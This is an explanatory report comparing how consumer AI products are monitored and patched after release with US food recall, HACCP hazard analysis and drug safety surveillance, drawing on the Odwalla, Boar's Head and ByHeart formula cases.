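# Monitoring and patching consumer AI compared with food recalls and drug safety surveillance

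## How faults are handled after a product reaches the public

Consumer AI means the chatbots, companion apps, image tools and other AI products that the public uses. People who want tighter rules for it often compare it with food. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI researcher who co-founded the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI in America is "less regulated even than sandwich shops" (transcript in dig.watch's *Town Hall*, 2026). Tegmark said that a café owner must let a health inspector into the kitchen before selling a first sandwich, and that an inspector who finds 53 rats will stop the sale, but that a company can sell an "AI girlfriend" to 12-year-olds without any inspection. Tegmark repeated the comparison that July in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, this time describing a New York shop with 18 rats.

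The comparison is older than Tegmark's version. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a London festival in September 2023 that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested in Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024) that AI should have at least as much regulation as a carton of milk. He repeated the comparison in October 2026, in Reuters' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026), and by then he also wanted companies to be legally required to write incident reports.

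### What the sandwich comparison gets right

A food business in New York City needs a permit, and the city inspects it once a year without warning. If inspectors find a public health hazard that the owner doesn't correct on the spot, the NYC Health Department can order the restaurant to close until the hazard is gone. The US federal government imposes nothing like this on chatbot makers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, judged that California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable models) had made this contrast less true in that state, but that it still held federally.

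A food shop may not have been inspected before it opens. According to NYC Business' *Food Service Establishment Permit*, an owner may open 22 days after applying, even if no inspector has visited. So the shop with 18 rats could legally trade for a while before its first inspection. In upstate New York, the Erie County Department of Health does arrange a visit before opening. Practice varies because the national text, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Food Code* (2022), is only a model that states and cities may adopt. Even so, a New York sandwich shop has an authority that knows it exists, inspects it unannounced and can close it.

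The remark also leaves out the law that applies to every business. State attorneys general already use consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws against AI companies, as PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) describes. Software Engineering Daily's *AI Regulation and What Every Tech Company Should Know* (2026) adds cybersecurity, employment and intellectual property law, and notes that the US has no federal counterpart to the European Union's AI Act. People hurt by a product can also sue. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, argues for using these tools before writing new laws. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout argues that AI companies are seeking exemptions from laws that already bind them.

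The US government also intervenes in AI. In June 2026, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models. The following month, Microsoft's Brad Smith described federal policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*).

It is unclear how much the general law achieves. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, observed that plaintiffs had had little success against technology companies in court. A lawsuit can make a company pay, and the prospect of one may make it careful. But lawsuits normally start only after somebody has a grievance, so they are a poor substitute for an inspector whose job is to look for faults.

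### Three systems

Regulators of food and medicine distinguish a hazard from a risk. A hazard is something in a product that can cause harm, such as *Salmonella* in raw chicken. Risk is how likely and how severe that harm is, which for the chicken depends mostly on whether someone cooks it. If a chatbot sometimes encourages users' delusions, that behavior is a hazard. The risk depends on how often it happens, how many vulnerable people use the chatbot and what happens to them.

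Food makers do most of their safety work before sale. US law requires most food factories to write a hazard analysis, listing the reasonably foreseeable hazards and how the factory controls each one. Some sectors must follow a stricter method called HACCP, which controls hazards at chosen steps in production. If unsafe food is sold anyway, the maker recalls it by removing or correcting what it has already distributed. The FDA has been able to order food recalls since 2011, though companies nearly always act first, and the agency grades each recall by how dangerous the food is. Recalls are least reliable for food already in people's homes, because each owner has to hear about the recall, check the lot number and throw the food away.

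Medicines face a stricter test before sale. A company must first persuade a regulator, with evidence from clinical trials, that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. But trials are too small to find rare side effects. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none of them has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence, roughly 3 divided by 3,000). If a million people then take the drug, up to about 1,000 of them could have the reaction. Approved drugs are therefore subject to pharmacovigilance, the detection, assessment and prevention of harmful effects of medicines in use. Manufacturers must pass on reports of suspected side effects, doctors and patients may send in their own, and regulators search these reports for signals, which are signs of a possible new link between a drug and a harm that justify investigation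 but don't prove the drug is the cause. A confirmed problem can lead to a new warning on the label, limits on who may take the drug, or its withdrawal.

Companies mostly handle faults in consumer AI by releasing a product, monitoring it and patching it. They do test their models first, and the UK's AI Security Institute examines major ones before release, under agreements that Reuters describes as voluntary. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) explains that such tests miss problems because a model may behave differently in a new setting or once someone connects it to a web browser. Nobody can list in advance everything the public will do with it, or what will happen when two AI systems interact. Drug makers face a similar problem with small trials, and it is a good argument for surveillance after release. When Stein and Dunlop wrote in June 2024, however, AI incidents were reported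 only through voluntary programmes, which they found less comprehensive than the government-backed schemes in other industries.

OpenAI, for example, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Kahn reports that in August 2026, nearly four years later, the company introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards around self-harm, eating disorders and explicit content, and with limits on romantic exchanges. Anyone whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18 gets this version automatically.

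### How a company changes a model that people already use

Most people use AI as a hosted service. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. It stays on computers that the company controls or rents, and the user's phone or browser only sends and receives text and pictures. The company can therefore change the product for everyone at once, which no food maker can do, and users don't have to do anything or even notice. Any such change meant to correct a fault is a patch, and there are five main kinds.

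Retraining alters the model's weights, usually by training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. This is the most fundamental fix and the slowest, often taking days or weeks with testing, and it can also change behaviour that the company meant to leave alone. A quicker fix is to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions in ordinary language that the company places before every conversation. An employee can do this in minutes, but models sometimes fail to follow instructions.

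A filter is a separate program that checks what users send or what the model produces and blocks whatever looks dangerous. The fault remains in the model, so a user who words a request in an unexpected way may get past the filter, and a strict filter will also block harmless requests. Disabling a feature, such as image editing, is cruder but more dependable, provided the company closes every route to it. It also takes the feature away from people who used it harmlessly. Finally, the company can roll the system back to an earlier version, which works well if a recent update introduced the fault but not if the earlier version already had it.

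Companies often combine these methods, adding a filter on the first day while they retrain the model. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, many patches make a fault rarer without removing it. A company that announces a fix may have cut the rate of bad answers by 90 percent.

None of this works on a model that people have downloaded. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy and run it without further contact with the developer. The developer can take the files down, publish a corrected version and ask everyone to switch, but it cannot alter or delete existing copies. People who have copies can share them, and can remove safeguards with some further training. Unlike unsafe food, which is eventually eaten or spoils, a file lasts indefinitely. A business that runs a downloaded model as a service can still patch that service,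 but not anyone else's copy.

A recall law could do less about AI models with open weights than about hosted ones. Russell told US senators in July 2023 that he supported forcing companies to recall AI systems that break the rules, according to FedScoop's *Billions flooding into private AI creation poses regulatory challenge, lawmakers told* (2023). The operator of a hosted model could obey such an order in an afternoon by switching the model off. A publisher of open weights could obey only in part, because it no longer controls every copy after release.

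### One timeline and two latencies

Contaminated formula, a painkiller and a chatbot go wrong in very different ways, but eight events are enough to compare them. The dates below come from an invented case in which a recipe chatbot recommends almond flour to people who ask for a nut-free substitute.

| Event | What it marks | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The public can get the product | 2 March |
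| First harm | The fault first hurts someone | 9 March |
| First report | Someone tells the maker or an authority | 12 March |
| Problem recognised | Someone able to act sees that there is a fault | 27 March |
| Decision | The maker or an authority settles what to do | 28 March |
| Fix live | The patch, recall or other remedy takes effect | 30 March |
| Exposure ended | Nobody can meet the fault any longer | 6 April |
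| Public told | The maker or an authority announces the fault | 10 April |

On 9 March a user with a nut allergy falls ill, and three days later she writes to the company. Her message sits in a queue until 27 March, when an employee notices that five complaints describe the same problem. The company chooses a filter the next day and switches it on two days later. But a supermarket's app runs an older copy of the chatbot without the filter, and the supermarket doesn't update it until 6 April.

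Detection latency is the time from the first harm until someone able to act recognises the problem, which is 18 days in this case. If nobody knows the date of the first harm, the count starts at release instead, which would give 25 days. Correction latency is the time from that recognition until people are no longer exposed, which is 10 days. Together they make 28 days in which the fault was live and at least one user knew it was harmful, yet the company could truthfully announce that it had fixed the fault within three days of finding it.

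The words "able to act" matter especially for AI because several firms may stand between the model and the person it harms. The supermarket could switch off its recipe feature but couldn't retrain the model, and the developer, which could, might never see the complaints sent to the supermarket. Stein and Dunlop found that even developers, hosts and application providers have only part of the information about what a system does in use.

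In a food recall, the public usually hears early because the warning prompts people to remove the product from their homes. With a hosted chatbot, the company can end the exposure before it explains the fault, if it explains at all.

Average detection times leave out harms that nobody has detected, so they make every system look faster than it is. Suppose a regulator has recorded four faults, detected after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days. The average is 25 days. If the regulator then searches harder and finds a fifth fault that went unnoticed for 400 days, the average rises to 100 days, even though surveillance has improved. An industry that barely looks for harm can therefore record short detection times, which is a reason to be wary of comparisons in which the drug system, with its compulsory reports and searches, looks slower than AI.

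Second, the speed of a fix doesn't show how many people encountered the fault first. Suppose the recipe chatbot gives its dangerous answer once in every 10,000 conversations. At 1,000 conversations a day, it gives about three such answers over the 28 days. At a million a day, it gives 2,800, though both latencies are the same.

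## Hazard analysis before sale: the rule for fruit juice

On 7 October 1996, the Californian company Odwalla made a batch of apple juice that contained *E. coli* O157:H7, a gut bacterium that can cause kidney failure, especially in small children. Odwalla sold its juice unpasteurised, so no step in the factory reliably killed the bacteria. Health officials in Washington State announced an outbreak on 30 October, 23 days after that batch was made. In *Outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Infections* (1996), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted 45 cases up to 6 November, by which time Odwalla had finished recalling everything it made with apple juice. The median age of the patients the CDC had details for was five.

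The final count was 70 cases, including 25 people who were hospitalized, 14 who developed a severe kidney syndrome and one who died, according to Cody, Glynn and colleagues (1999), in *An Outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Infection from Unpasteurized Commercial Apple Juice*. They traced almost all cases to the juice from 7 October and suspected the apples. Two lots had come from an orchard frequented by deer that carried the bacterium, and a third included decayed apples coated in wax. They concluded that the plant's standard procedures had not been enough, even though the plant was state of the art.

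In June 1996 a US Army inspector toured the plant and found what she considered a high bacterial count in a sample, according to *Army Gave Warning of Apple Juice Danger*, a press story reposted by the law firm Marler Clark. The Army declined to stock the juice, but this protected only people who shopped at Army stores. No federal rule then required juice makers to write down what could go wrong with their products and how they would prevent it.

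The FDA proposed such a rule in April 1998 and published the final version, *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2001), in January 2001. Large firms had to comply from January 2002, small ones a year later and very small ones in January 2004, more than seven years after the outbreak. In the meantime, two *Salmonella* outbreaks from unpasteurised orange juice caused 423 known cases in 1999 and 143 in 2000. Many people objected that the smallest producers had the longest to comply, because they considered those producers the most likely source of contaminated juice. The FDA answered that it wanted to start with the firms that supplied the most people, and that untreated juice already had to carry a warning label.

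### Why inspection and testing were not enough

HACCP, the method behind the rule, dates from the early US space programme, according to Food Safety Magazine. The food company Pillsbury developed it with NASA and the US Army because testing finished food could not guarantee that astronauts' meals were safe. A laboratory test usually destroys the sample, so nobody can test the packet that the astronaut will eat. Testing other packets doesn't help much if contamination is rare. If one packet in 1,000 is contaminated, a laboratory that tests 100 packets will find nothing about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905).

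Testing juice can also miss contamination. The test that several states used in surveys could miss contamination below one cell per 3.33 millilitres, so a 240-millilitre glass could hold about 70 cells and still pass. Microbes spread unevenly through a batch, and fresh juice doesn't keep long enough for extensive testing before sale.

Several people suggested that the FDA simply inspect juice makers more often. The agency replied that "safety cannot be effectively inspected into foods". An inspector sees only one day's work, but a factory's own records can cover every day and show, for example, that a temperature has been drifting down for weeks. The FDA's reply is a problem for anyone who uses the sandwich shop as a model for AI regulation, because the inspector is the part of that comparison that holds up best.

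The FDA also decided against requiring all juice makers to pasteurise. Heat does not eliminate lead, broken glass or some mould toxins, and requiring pasteurisation would have discouraged firms from developing other methods, such as ultraviolet treatment. Warning labels work only if people read them and act on them, so the FDA treated them as a stopgap for most juice. The rule exempts shops that make juice and sell it only directly to consumers, so labels remain the long-term measure for those shops.

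### The seven principles in one juice plant

The FDA's *Juice Hazard Analysis Critical Control Point Hazards and Controls Guidance* (2004) includes a worked example for a plant that presses local apples, pasteurises the juice and sells it chilled in plastic bottles.

The first principle is to analyse the **hazards**. A trained team follows the apples from the delivery bay to the lorry and lists what could make the juice dangerous at each step. In the example, the team lists microbes on the apples, metal from worn grinder blades, pesticide residues, and patulin, a toxin that comes from mould on damaged fruit and survives pasteurisation. Under the US regulation, published online as eCFR's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (2001), the team must then decide whether a "prudent processor" would control each one, given past experience, illness data and scientific reports.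 The team keeps three and drops pesticides, because unlawful residues are infrequent in American produce and seldom do severe harm. It must put this reasoning in writing so that an inspector can review and dispute it.

Next the team chooses the **critical control points**, the steps at which it can prevent a hazard, remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level. These often come after the step that introduces the hazard. For example, a screen further down the line catches the metal shed by the grinder. Each control point needs a **critical limit**, a way of **monitoring** it and a **corrective action** for when the juice misses the limit. The example plant has four control points.

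| Critical control point | Hazard | Critical limit | Monitoring | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving apples | Patulin | Supplier guarantees that the shipment contains no fallen fruit | Manager checks for the guarantee with every shipment | Reject the shipment |
| Culling | Patulin | Undamaged apples only | Inspector watches the belt continuously | Stop the belt, remove damaged fruit, adjust the speed if necessary |
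| Screen | Metal fragments | Screen intact and in place | Worker looks at it daily | Hold the juice, then rework, divert or destroy it; replace the screen |
| Pasteuriser | *E. coli* O157:H7 and the parasite *Cryptosporidium* | At least 160°F (71°C) for 6 seconds | Recorder logs the temperature continuously and the operator checks it hourly; operator checks the pump setting daily | Hold the juice, then reprocess, divert or destroy it; adjust the pasteuriser |

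The less often the plant checks a step, the more juice it has to hold when something goes wrong. An operator who checks the temperature every hour will normally notice a cold pasteuriser within the hour. But if the screen tears just after its daily check, a whole day's juice is suspect. The same delay in detection matters after sale, but before sale the juice is more likely to still be in the building.

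The sixth principle, **verification**, means checking that the system works as the team designed it. Staff compare the temperature recorder with a mercury thermometer every day and test the pump's flow rate every month. A trained person reviews the monitoring logs within a week. The company must also check customer complaints for any that reveal a gap in the plan. Verification includes validation, which means checking that the limits themselves are good enough. In this case, researchers at the University of Wisconsin had found that six seconds at 160°F killed enough *E. coli* in apple cider. Scientists had studied *Cryptosporidium* less, but the FDA judged from a cautious reading of the evidence that the same treatment would control it.

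Finally, the plant keeps **records**. Staff must write down the actual temperature when they see it, so a tick in a box won't do.

Citrus juice makers may disinfect the peel instead of treating the juice. Because this is less certain to work, those who do it must test the finished juice for ordinary *E. coli*, which is usually harmless but a sign of faecal contamination. They must review their records after one positive result. If two in seven consecutive tests are positive, they must treat the process as having failed and use another until they have fixed the first. The FDA chose that threshold because properly treated juice would reach it by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The agency also suggests treating two positives in 17 tests as an early warning. Drug regulators face a similar choice when they search side-effect reports for signals, since a lower threshold finds problems sooner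 but raises more false alarms.

### What a 5-log reduction means

The pasteuriser's limit of 160°F for six seconds comes from a requirement in eCFR's *Process controls*. Juice makers must achieve a "5 log", or 100,000-fold, reduction in the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to occur in their juice, and the reduction must last for the juice's shelf life.

Suppose each serving from a contaminated batch contains 1,000 live cells. A 5-log treatment reduces that number by a factor of 100,000, to an average of 0.01 per serving, so about one serving in 100 still contains a live cell.

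Real juice can be more contaminated than that before treatment. The FDA puts likely contamination in untreated juice at 10 or 100 organisms per gram, which is 2,400 or 24,000 in a 240-gram glass. A treatment that only just met the standard would then leave a live cell in about one glass in 42 at the lower level and one in five at the higher. The legal standard therefore allows some risk, although these odds apply only to contaminated batches and ordinary pasteurisation kills far more than the minimum.

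People disagreed about how much risk the rule should allow. Some cider makers wanted to require a three-log (1,000-fold) reduction in bacteria, and one comment cited a survey of apples at Maryland mills that had found no *E. coli*. Another commenter favoured seven logs, and another wanted zero tolerance, arguing that a single cell of O157:H7 could kill. The FDA replied that no process can be shown to achieve zero, because no test can confirm that no bacteria remain. It relied on an expert committee that had taken the levels likely to occur in juice and added a 100-fold safety margin. The committee had also considered fruit contaminated with cattle dung and decided that a five-log reduction would be enough. The agency refused to base the standard on what existing equipment could achieve, saying that it had to be based on safety.

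### Extending the duty to other food

By 2001, seafood, meat and poultry already had their own HACCP rules. In the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, Congress extended written hazard analysis to most other food factories, though juice makers remain under their own rule. The first of the newly covered factories have needed a food safety plan since September 2016 (*All Set for FSMA*, Food Safety Magazine). The detailed requirements are in Part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), under "Hazard Analysis and Risk-Based Preventive Controls".

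Part 117 is broader than the juice rule in two ways. A juice maker has to control hazards that are "reasonably likely to occur", but a factory under Part 117 must first consider every "known or reasonably foreseeable" hazard, including any with the potential to be associated with the food or the building, and then decide which ones need a control. The analysis can include a hazard that has never hurt any of the factory's customers. Part 117 also allows controls outside critical control points, such as cleaning routines, allergen procedures and checks on suppliers. A factory with a hazard that needs a control must also have a written recall plan.

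A factory must reanalyse its plan at least every three years, and sooner if a significant change in its operations could create a new hazard or make an old one considerably worse. It must normally do this before the change takes effect. New information about a hazard, an unexpected safety problem or a control found not to work also triggers a reanalysis, and the FDA can demand one when the science changes. Juice makers must revalidate their plans every year and whenever they make a change that could affect the hazard analysis. The regulation's examples include new ingredients, new packaging, different intended consumers and changes to "computers and their software".

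Neither rule makes a factory wait for the government to approve its plan. When someone proposed this for juice, the FDA said that it would overburden the agency without much benefit to public health, because inspectors can judge a plan best by watching the plant run. It promised to inspect high-risk juice makers every year instead. But if a company has no adequate plan, or doesn't follow the one it has, its juice is legally adulterated, even if nobody has fallen ill.

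### Evidence that the rules work

The best estimate of the juice rule's effect comes from Minor and Parrett (2017), *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*. They used CDC data on illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008 and applied difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that a rule affects over the same years. They estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared well with its costs.

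The method removes trends that juice shares with the comparison group, but not the effects of changes specific to juice, such as the warning labels introduced in 1998. Cody and colleagues also reported that the Odwalla outbreak had led to widespread changes in the fresh juice industry, so some producers had probably made their juice safer before the law required it. The number and size of outbreaks also vary greatly from year to year. The FDA knew of no juice outbreaks in 1997 or 1998, although no HACCP rule was in force, and then a single outbreak in 1999 made hundreds of people ill. A study that includes that outbreak in its "before" period is likely to find some improvement afterwards, regardless of the rule's effect.

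The estimate of about 500 cases prevented a year is also a little surprising, because the outbreaks that the FDA listed for 1999 and 2000 total only 615 cases, or roughly 308 a year. The estimate could still be right if it covers more products or allows for unreported cases, or if juice would otherwise have become more dangerous. Vojdani, Beuchat and Tauxe (2008), in *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005*, described a growing problem since the early 1990s. The rule probably reduced illness, but the estimate of how much is far less certain.

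The meat and poultry rule of 1996 is harder to evaluate. It introduced HACCP together with new cleaning procedures and *Salmonella* testing standards, so any of them could have caused a fall in illness. The CDC's network for actively tracking foodborne infections also began only that year, so there is little good data from before the rule.

HACCP has a clearer weakness with food that people eat raw. *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that HACCP failed for raw oysters because no step in handling them removes the contamination. It reports that illnesses from oysters had nearly doubled by 2011 despite the seafood rule. The increase alone doesn't prove much, since people may have eaten more oysters or doctors may have reported more cases. But the reasoning is sound, because a hazard analysis can describe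 a danger without reducing it if the factory has no step like pasteurisation. The same difficulty may also arise with chatbots.

### The Boar's Head outbreak of 2024

Liverwurst does have such a step, because the maker cooks it. Even so, in 2024 liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, caused an outbreak of *Listeria*, a bacterium especially dangerous to older people and in pregnancy. Meat+Poultry's *USDA reports Boar's Head plant with 'inadequate sanitation practices'* (2025) gives the final toll as 61 people ill in 19 states, of whom 60 were hospitalized and 10 died.

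Cooking kills *Listeria*, but the bacterium can live in a plant's drains and damp corners, get onto the meat after cooking and multiply in a refrigerator. The plant must therefore clean as well as cook, and cleaning has no critical limit as simple as 160°F for six seconds.

The plant had been legally required to follow a HACCP plan for more than two decades. It was also supervised much more closely than any juice maker, because the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) sends inspectors to meat plants daily. Nearly two years before the outbreak, inspectors found rusted equipment, green mould and dripping condensation, and warned of "major deficiencies" that could pose an "imminent threat", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Boar's Head plant posed an 'imminent threat' years before listeria outbreak* (2024). The plant stayed open, and in the year before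 the recall inspectors recorded 69 more violations, on 57 separate days by the count in The Week's *Mold, bugs at listeria-linked Boar's Head meat plant*. ABC News' *Boar's Head plant linked to deadly outbreak broke food safety rules* describes liquid dripping from ceilings, and meat and fat left on walls, floors and equipment.

In *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), FSIS dates the first illnesses to May 2024 and says it worked with health agencies to find the source during July. Boar's Head recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat on 29 July. Detection took about two months from the first illness. But officials with the power to stop production had known about the conditions in the plant for nearly two years, and they used it only after people had died, when FSIS suspended inspection. Suspension closes a meat plant because American law forbids it to sell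 uninspected meat.

This warning is easier to see now than it was in 2022, because violations are common and most don't lead to an outbreak. Records that journalists obtained from three other Boar's Head factories showed similar problems between 2019 and 2024, including mould, insects and "unidentified slime" (Fortune, 2025), yet investigators traced the 2024 outbreak to Jarratt. If FSIS had closed every plant with a record like that, it would have closed some that weren't about to make anyone ill. But inspectors don't have to predict an outbreak to insist that a plant fix faults they repeatedly record, and at Jarratt that didn't happen.

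## A food recall step by step: ByHeart infant formula, 2025

A baby gets infant botulism by swallowing spores of *Clostridium botulinum*, a soil bacterium. The spores grow in the gut and release a toxin that weakens the baby's muscles, sometimes until it cannot breathe. Older children and adults can usually swallow the spores without harm. The US normally has 150 to 180 cases a year, according to the CDC (2025), and investigators never find the source of most. Nobody had traced an American outbreak to infant formula until November 2025, when ByHeart, a New York company with about 1% of the market, recalled every can it had on sale.

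The FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025) gives a final count of 48 infants in 17 states. All went to hospital and survived.

### How California noticed

Doctors treat infant botulism with an antibody drug called BabyBIG, which only a programme at the California Department of Public Health supplies. A doctor in any state who suspects the disease therefore has to contact the programme, where staff record what the baby has been eating. The department's *Outbreak of Infant Botulism Linked to ByHeart Infant Formula* (2025) reminded doctors that they must also report suspected cases to their local health department. Doctors who forget this legal requirement will still call California because they need the drug.

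*Multistate Infant Botulism Outbreak Associated with Powdered Infant Formula* (Khouri, 2026) reports that in late October 2025 the programme sent the drug to three newborns who had drunk ByHeart. Laboratories also confirmed botulism from type A toxin in two babies who had drunk ByHeart, one in Pennsylvania and one in Rhode Island. The toxin type was unusual, because 98% of Pennsylvania's cases are type B and Rhode Island had never identified a type A case. The programme told the CDC and the FDA on 5 November.

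Between 1 August and 10 November, 84 American infants received treatment for botulism, and 36 of them had drunk some powdered formula. Fifteen of those 36 had drunk ByHeart, compared with fewer than one expected from its 1% share of sales.

Officials phoned ByHeart on the evening of 7 November and recommended a recall. They knew of 13 cases but had no laboratory evidence against the formula. The first positive test, on an opened can in California, came the next day and was only preliminary. Confirmation could have taken two weeks or more, because laboratories must first activate the spores and few have the equipment.

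On 8 November ByHeart recalled two batches that parents of sick babies had reported using, and told customers that the recall covered no others. But parents soon reported using other batches, as the CDC's *Investigation Update* (2025) explains, and the FDA asked for a wider recall. ByHeart recalled all its formula on 11 November. A laboratory later found the bacterium in an unopened can from a third batch, so the first recall had left contaminated formula on sale.

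The batch code, or lot code, on the bottom of each can identifies its production run. A company that knows which batches are bad can use the codes to recall those cans and leave the rest on sale, which saves food and money. On 8 November, ByHeart knew only which batches a few parents had named.

The notices also gave conflicting advice. In its first notice, ByHeart told parents to throw out the affected cans. On the same day, California's health department asked them not to discard any before checking with local officials, who might want to test the cans. In its notice of the full recall, ByHeart told parents to label the container "DO NOT USE" and keep it for 30 days.

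### The two latencies

The CDC at first counted only illnesses since 1 August 2025. In December it reviewed older records and added ten confirmed cases, the earliest beginning on 24 December 2023, according to the CDC's *When People Got Sick* (2025).

| Event | Date | ByHeart |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 23 March 2022 | The formula becomes available |
| First harm | 24 December 2023 | The earliest illness later linked to it begins |
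| First report | Late December 2023 | The California programme learns that a baby with botulism had drunk ByHeart |
| Problem recognised | 5 November 2025 | California alerts the CDC and the FDA |
| Decision | 7 November 2025 | The agencies recommend a recall |
| Public told | 8 November 2025 | ByHeart and health officials publish warnings |
| Fix live | 8 and 11 November 2025 | ByHeart recalls two batches, then everything |
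| Exposure ended | Unknown, after 26 November 2025 | Formula remains in some shops and homes |

Detection latency was 682 days. The CDC says that California notified it on 7 November, not 5 November, which would add two days.

That figure may be a little unfair to the people watching, because the first few cases could have been coincidences. Suppose about 165 American babies get botulism each year, 30% to 43% of them have drunk powdered formula, and 1% of those drank ByHeart. (Among babies treated between August and November 2025, the share who had drunk powdered formula was 30% excluding the ByHeart cases and 43% including them.) We would then expect one or two ByHeart drinkers to get botulism by chance between the launch and the end of 2024. There were three, so nobody had much reason to suspect the formula.

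The next seven cases are harder to attribute to chance, which would have produced fewer than one between March and July 2025, when the babies fell ill. Khouri explains that the programme didn't suspect a common source because the toxin types matched the usual geographic pattern. But the programme was already recording what each baby ate, and routinely comparing each brand's share of cases with its market share might have revealed the problem by early summer.

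Correction latency was much shorter, though its exact length is unknown. ByHeart took six days from California's alert to recall everything. Inspectors were still finding cans in shops on 26 November, 21 days after the alert. The FDA said in mid-December that it had received no reports of formula on shelves since 26 November, but on 23 January 2026 it said such reports were continuing. It may have repeated the wording of an earlier update. Cans in people's homes are even harder to count. The first two batches had a use-by date of 1 December 2026, so a family that missed the news could have kept using them for a year.

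### Why outbreaks surface late

Most outbreaks of food poisoning are discovered through laboratory tests. Someone eats contaminated food, falls ill hours or days later and eventually sees a doctor, who may send a sample for testing. If the laboratory finds *Salmonella*, for example, it passes the bacteria to a public laboratory, which reads their DNA and compares it with samples from other patients. Several close matches suggest a common source. Interviewers then ask those patients what they ate before they fell ill, but many no longer remember well.

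The CDC says it usually takes three to four weeks to establish that a sick person is part of an outbreak. People who never see a doctor, or whose doctor doesn't order a test, are not counted.

Infant botulism cases skip some of these steps. Doctors diagnose the disease from its symptoms and are told to treat it without waiting for the stool test, so California officials learn of a case early. But symptoms can take several weeks to appear after a feed, so interviewers must ask about everything the baby ate in the month before. The disease is so rare that even a contaminated brand may produce only one case a month, each in a different state.

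The case count therefore kept rising after the recall. On 8 November the agencies knew of 13 babies who had fallen ill since August, and the final count for the same period was 38. Some of the other 25 fell ill after the recall, the last of them on 29 November, but others were already ill and hadn't yet been counted.

### Reporting duties and recall powers

Most American food makers must file a report with the FDA's Reportable Food Registry within 24 hours of determining that there is a reasonable probability that a food will cause serious harm or death. Infant formula is exempt because it has its own rule. A formula maker must "promptly" notify the FDA when it has knowledge that reasonably supports the conclusion that formula it has shipped may be adulterated or misbranded. It must also phone the agency within 24 hours of deciding on a recall.

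ByHeart was therefore bound by the formula rule. The registry did apply to the companies that supplied ByHeart's milk powder, because an ingredient isn't infant formula. Neither rule would have exposed the outbreak sooner unless a company had found the bacterium or had good reason to suspect it. The California programme had the medical reports. According to Good Morning America, ByHeart said officials didn't tell it about the ten earlier cases until 10 December 2025.

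Formula makers also did not have to test for botulism spores. Kyle Diamantas, the FDA's senior food official, called such a requirement a "real possibility" in Claims Journal (2026). It would have limited benefit because tests of finished formula, like tests of juice, can miss contamination. When ByHeart had 36 samples tested after the recall, only six were positive.

When a company recalls food, the FDA assigns the recall to one of three classes. *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process* (HHS OIG, 2017), an audit by the US health department's Inspector General, gives their definitions.

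| Class | Expected harm from the product |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm |
| III | Harm is unlikely |

The FDA classified the ByHeart recall as Class I. The class helps the FDA judge whether the company's plan is adequate, but the FDA may assign it too late to affect the first days of a recall. The FDA's record, copied in RegDataLab's *H-0249-2026 Class I Ongoing* (2025), has a report date of 17 December, 39 days after the recall began. The record covers about 3.5 million cans and 3.5 million single-serve packets. These appear to include two years of production, so babies had probably drunk much of the formula already.

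The same record lists the recall as voluntary, which means only that the FDA didn't order it. The agency told ByHeart what it wanted, and ByHeart agreed.

If a company refuses to recall a food, the FDA can use the powers it gained in 2011. It must first determine that the food is probably adulterated or has an undeclared allergen, and that it could cause serious harm or death. The FDA then writes to the company and offers it a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company still refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distribution, offer it an informal hearing and then order the recall. By August 2016 the agency had started this process only twice. One case involved pet food with *Salmonella*, which the FDA knew about in September 2012, five months before it started the process.

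These powers don't cover infant formula, but the FDA has an older, simpler power that does. If the FDA determines that adulterated or misbranded formula is a risk to health, the maker must immediately recall it from shops as well as warehouses. ByHeart knew the FDA had this power, but the FDA didn't need to use it.

### Formula still on the shelves

A recalling company has to notify its customers and then carry out effectiveness checks, contacting them to confirm that they received the notice and acted on it. The FDA and state officials also do their own checks. After the ByHeart recall, they made more than 4,000 in shops, and the FDA (2025) reported that they found recalled formula in over 175 places across 36 states. That is about one for every 23 checks, but the share of shops that failed could be different because officials may have visited some shops twice or chosen those they suspected.

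Some shop staff didn't know about the recall, and others were unsure which batches it covered. ByHeart had expanded it from two batches to all of its formula within three days, which probably added to the confusion. Some shops cleared their shelves but then restocked them from a later delivery, and several put returned cans back on sale. One retailer began discounting the formula five days after ByHeart had recalled all of it.

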